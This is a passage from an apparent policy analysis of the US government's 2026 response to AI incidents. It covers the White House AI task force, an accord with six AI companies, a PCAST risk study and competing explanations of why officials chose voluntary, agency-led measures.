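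Researchers can't use this comparison to attribute every change after July to the attack on Hugging Face, because several other AI incidents came to light that summer, AI developers publicly called for a slower pace, and models continued to improve. But the visa incident and Clayton's explanation show that incidents of this kind affected what the task force chose to work on.

### Whom did the White House consult?

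In the public record of the autumn's meetings, officials met mostly with AI companies. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies met Trump at the White House to sign the accord. After the task force first met on 15 October, Clayton said it would stay in dialogue with frontier developers. On 3 December, task force members met representatives of all six companies again, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to appoint internal teams and outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

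Outside researchers had a much smaller visible role. Trump announced that the task force would engage consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and industry leaders. The list, as reported by CBS News, did not include think tanks or universities, though some researchers work for public interest groups. Condoleezza Rice of the Hoover Institution is taking part, but her experience as secretary of state would be enough to explain her invitation.

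The task force commissioned an outside study of AI's risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of AI models. Sacks, who chairs the council, will lead the study. Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) reports that almost all of the council's first 13 members were current or former chief executives of major technology companies, and almost none were university scientists. Technical experts can learn a lot from company leaders, but those leaders have an interest in how the government describes the risks.

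Companies had this access well before the attack, so their access in the autumn of 2026 was not just a response to the emergency. In December 2025, representatives of 24 technology companies met the energy secretary and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to discuss using AI in government science. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) names Nvidia, Google and OpenAI among the companies.

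The record probably exaggerates the difference between companies and think tanks, because the White House publicises meetings with famous executives while a researcher's briefing to a junior official leaves no public record. Some practitioners in IST's survey nevertheless thought the government lacked the expertise to check companies' claims, and warned that companies could use this to shape policy. Their concern is evidence of what experienced staff fear, but it doesn't establish that a company changed a particular decision.

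Access to officials also has limits. The chief executives had many chances to tell Washington when they expected AGI, yet the accord and the task force's reported plans contain no date. Amodei, the best-known advocate of a slowdown among them, attended the signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated the companies' promises as a success. Amodei was included and got the outside audits he wanted, but not a slower pace.

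### Which explanations fit best?

The evidence best supports the view that officials adopted framings when dramatic events coincided with tasks their agencies could perform. Incident reporting is a good test because CLTR, CSET and FAS had all proposed versions of it before July. American agencies could have taken up the idea earlier, but the White House made it a priority only after the summer's incidents, so a workable task was not enough by itself, much as Kingdon would have expected.

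The attack alone was not enough either, because people used AI's dangers to argue for very different policies. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The administration instead preferred measures that existing officials could carry out. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Emil Michael of the Pentagon will lead work on reporting and response, and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission will lead work on law enforcement. The task force will send questions about jobs to the Department of Labor.

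Scott Kupor's appointment to lead the committee on critical infrastructure fits this explanation poorly, because the government personnel office he runs has little to do with power stations or water supplies. His background in venture capital may have mattered more than his agency's powers. If so, the appointment would better support explanations based on political ties or company access.

Officials in Congress also chose a clear task. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In IST's survey, 96 per cent of respondents agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The committee left out a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The narrower rule gives military commanders a definite instruction that they can follow without knowing when AGI will arrive.

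Political allegiance doesn't explain the change after July very well, because Trump was president throughout. It better explains why the response remained voluntary. Hindustan Times reports that two Democratic representatives, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether a task force could provide lasting protection. But several influential senators from Trump's own Republican Party did not know about the task force before he announced it, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, citing Politico.

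The evidence doesn't show whether officials adopted the self-policing framing out of political allegiance or because companies had access to them. Most of the company leaders with access prefer light rules, and so do Trump and his closest advisers. Amodei's case comes closest to a test, because he had access but was unpopular with Trump's supporters, and his call for a slower pace failed. That suggests access works better for people whose ideas the president already likes, though Amodei may have failed because the other companies outnumbered him.

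It is equally hard to tell whether officials rejected a pause because of rivalry with China or out of allegiance. Vance and Kupor argued that rivals would continue if America stopped, and they may well believe it. But Trump has also praised AI for the prosperity it brings, and he might oppose a pause even if China had no AI industry. Private records and memoirs might show which reason mattered more, but no memoir covering these decisions appears to have been published.

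The task force's recommendations could help distinguish between some of these explanations. If the companies object to a legal duty to report breaches and the task force recommends one anyway, company access will look less important than the incidents and the agencies' needs. If it keeps reporting voluntary after such objections, access and allegiance will both look more important, but outsiders still won't know which one decided the outcome. The White House counts the group's 120 days from its October meeting, so the recommendations should arrive by about 12 February 2027.
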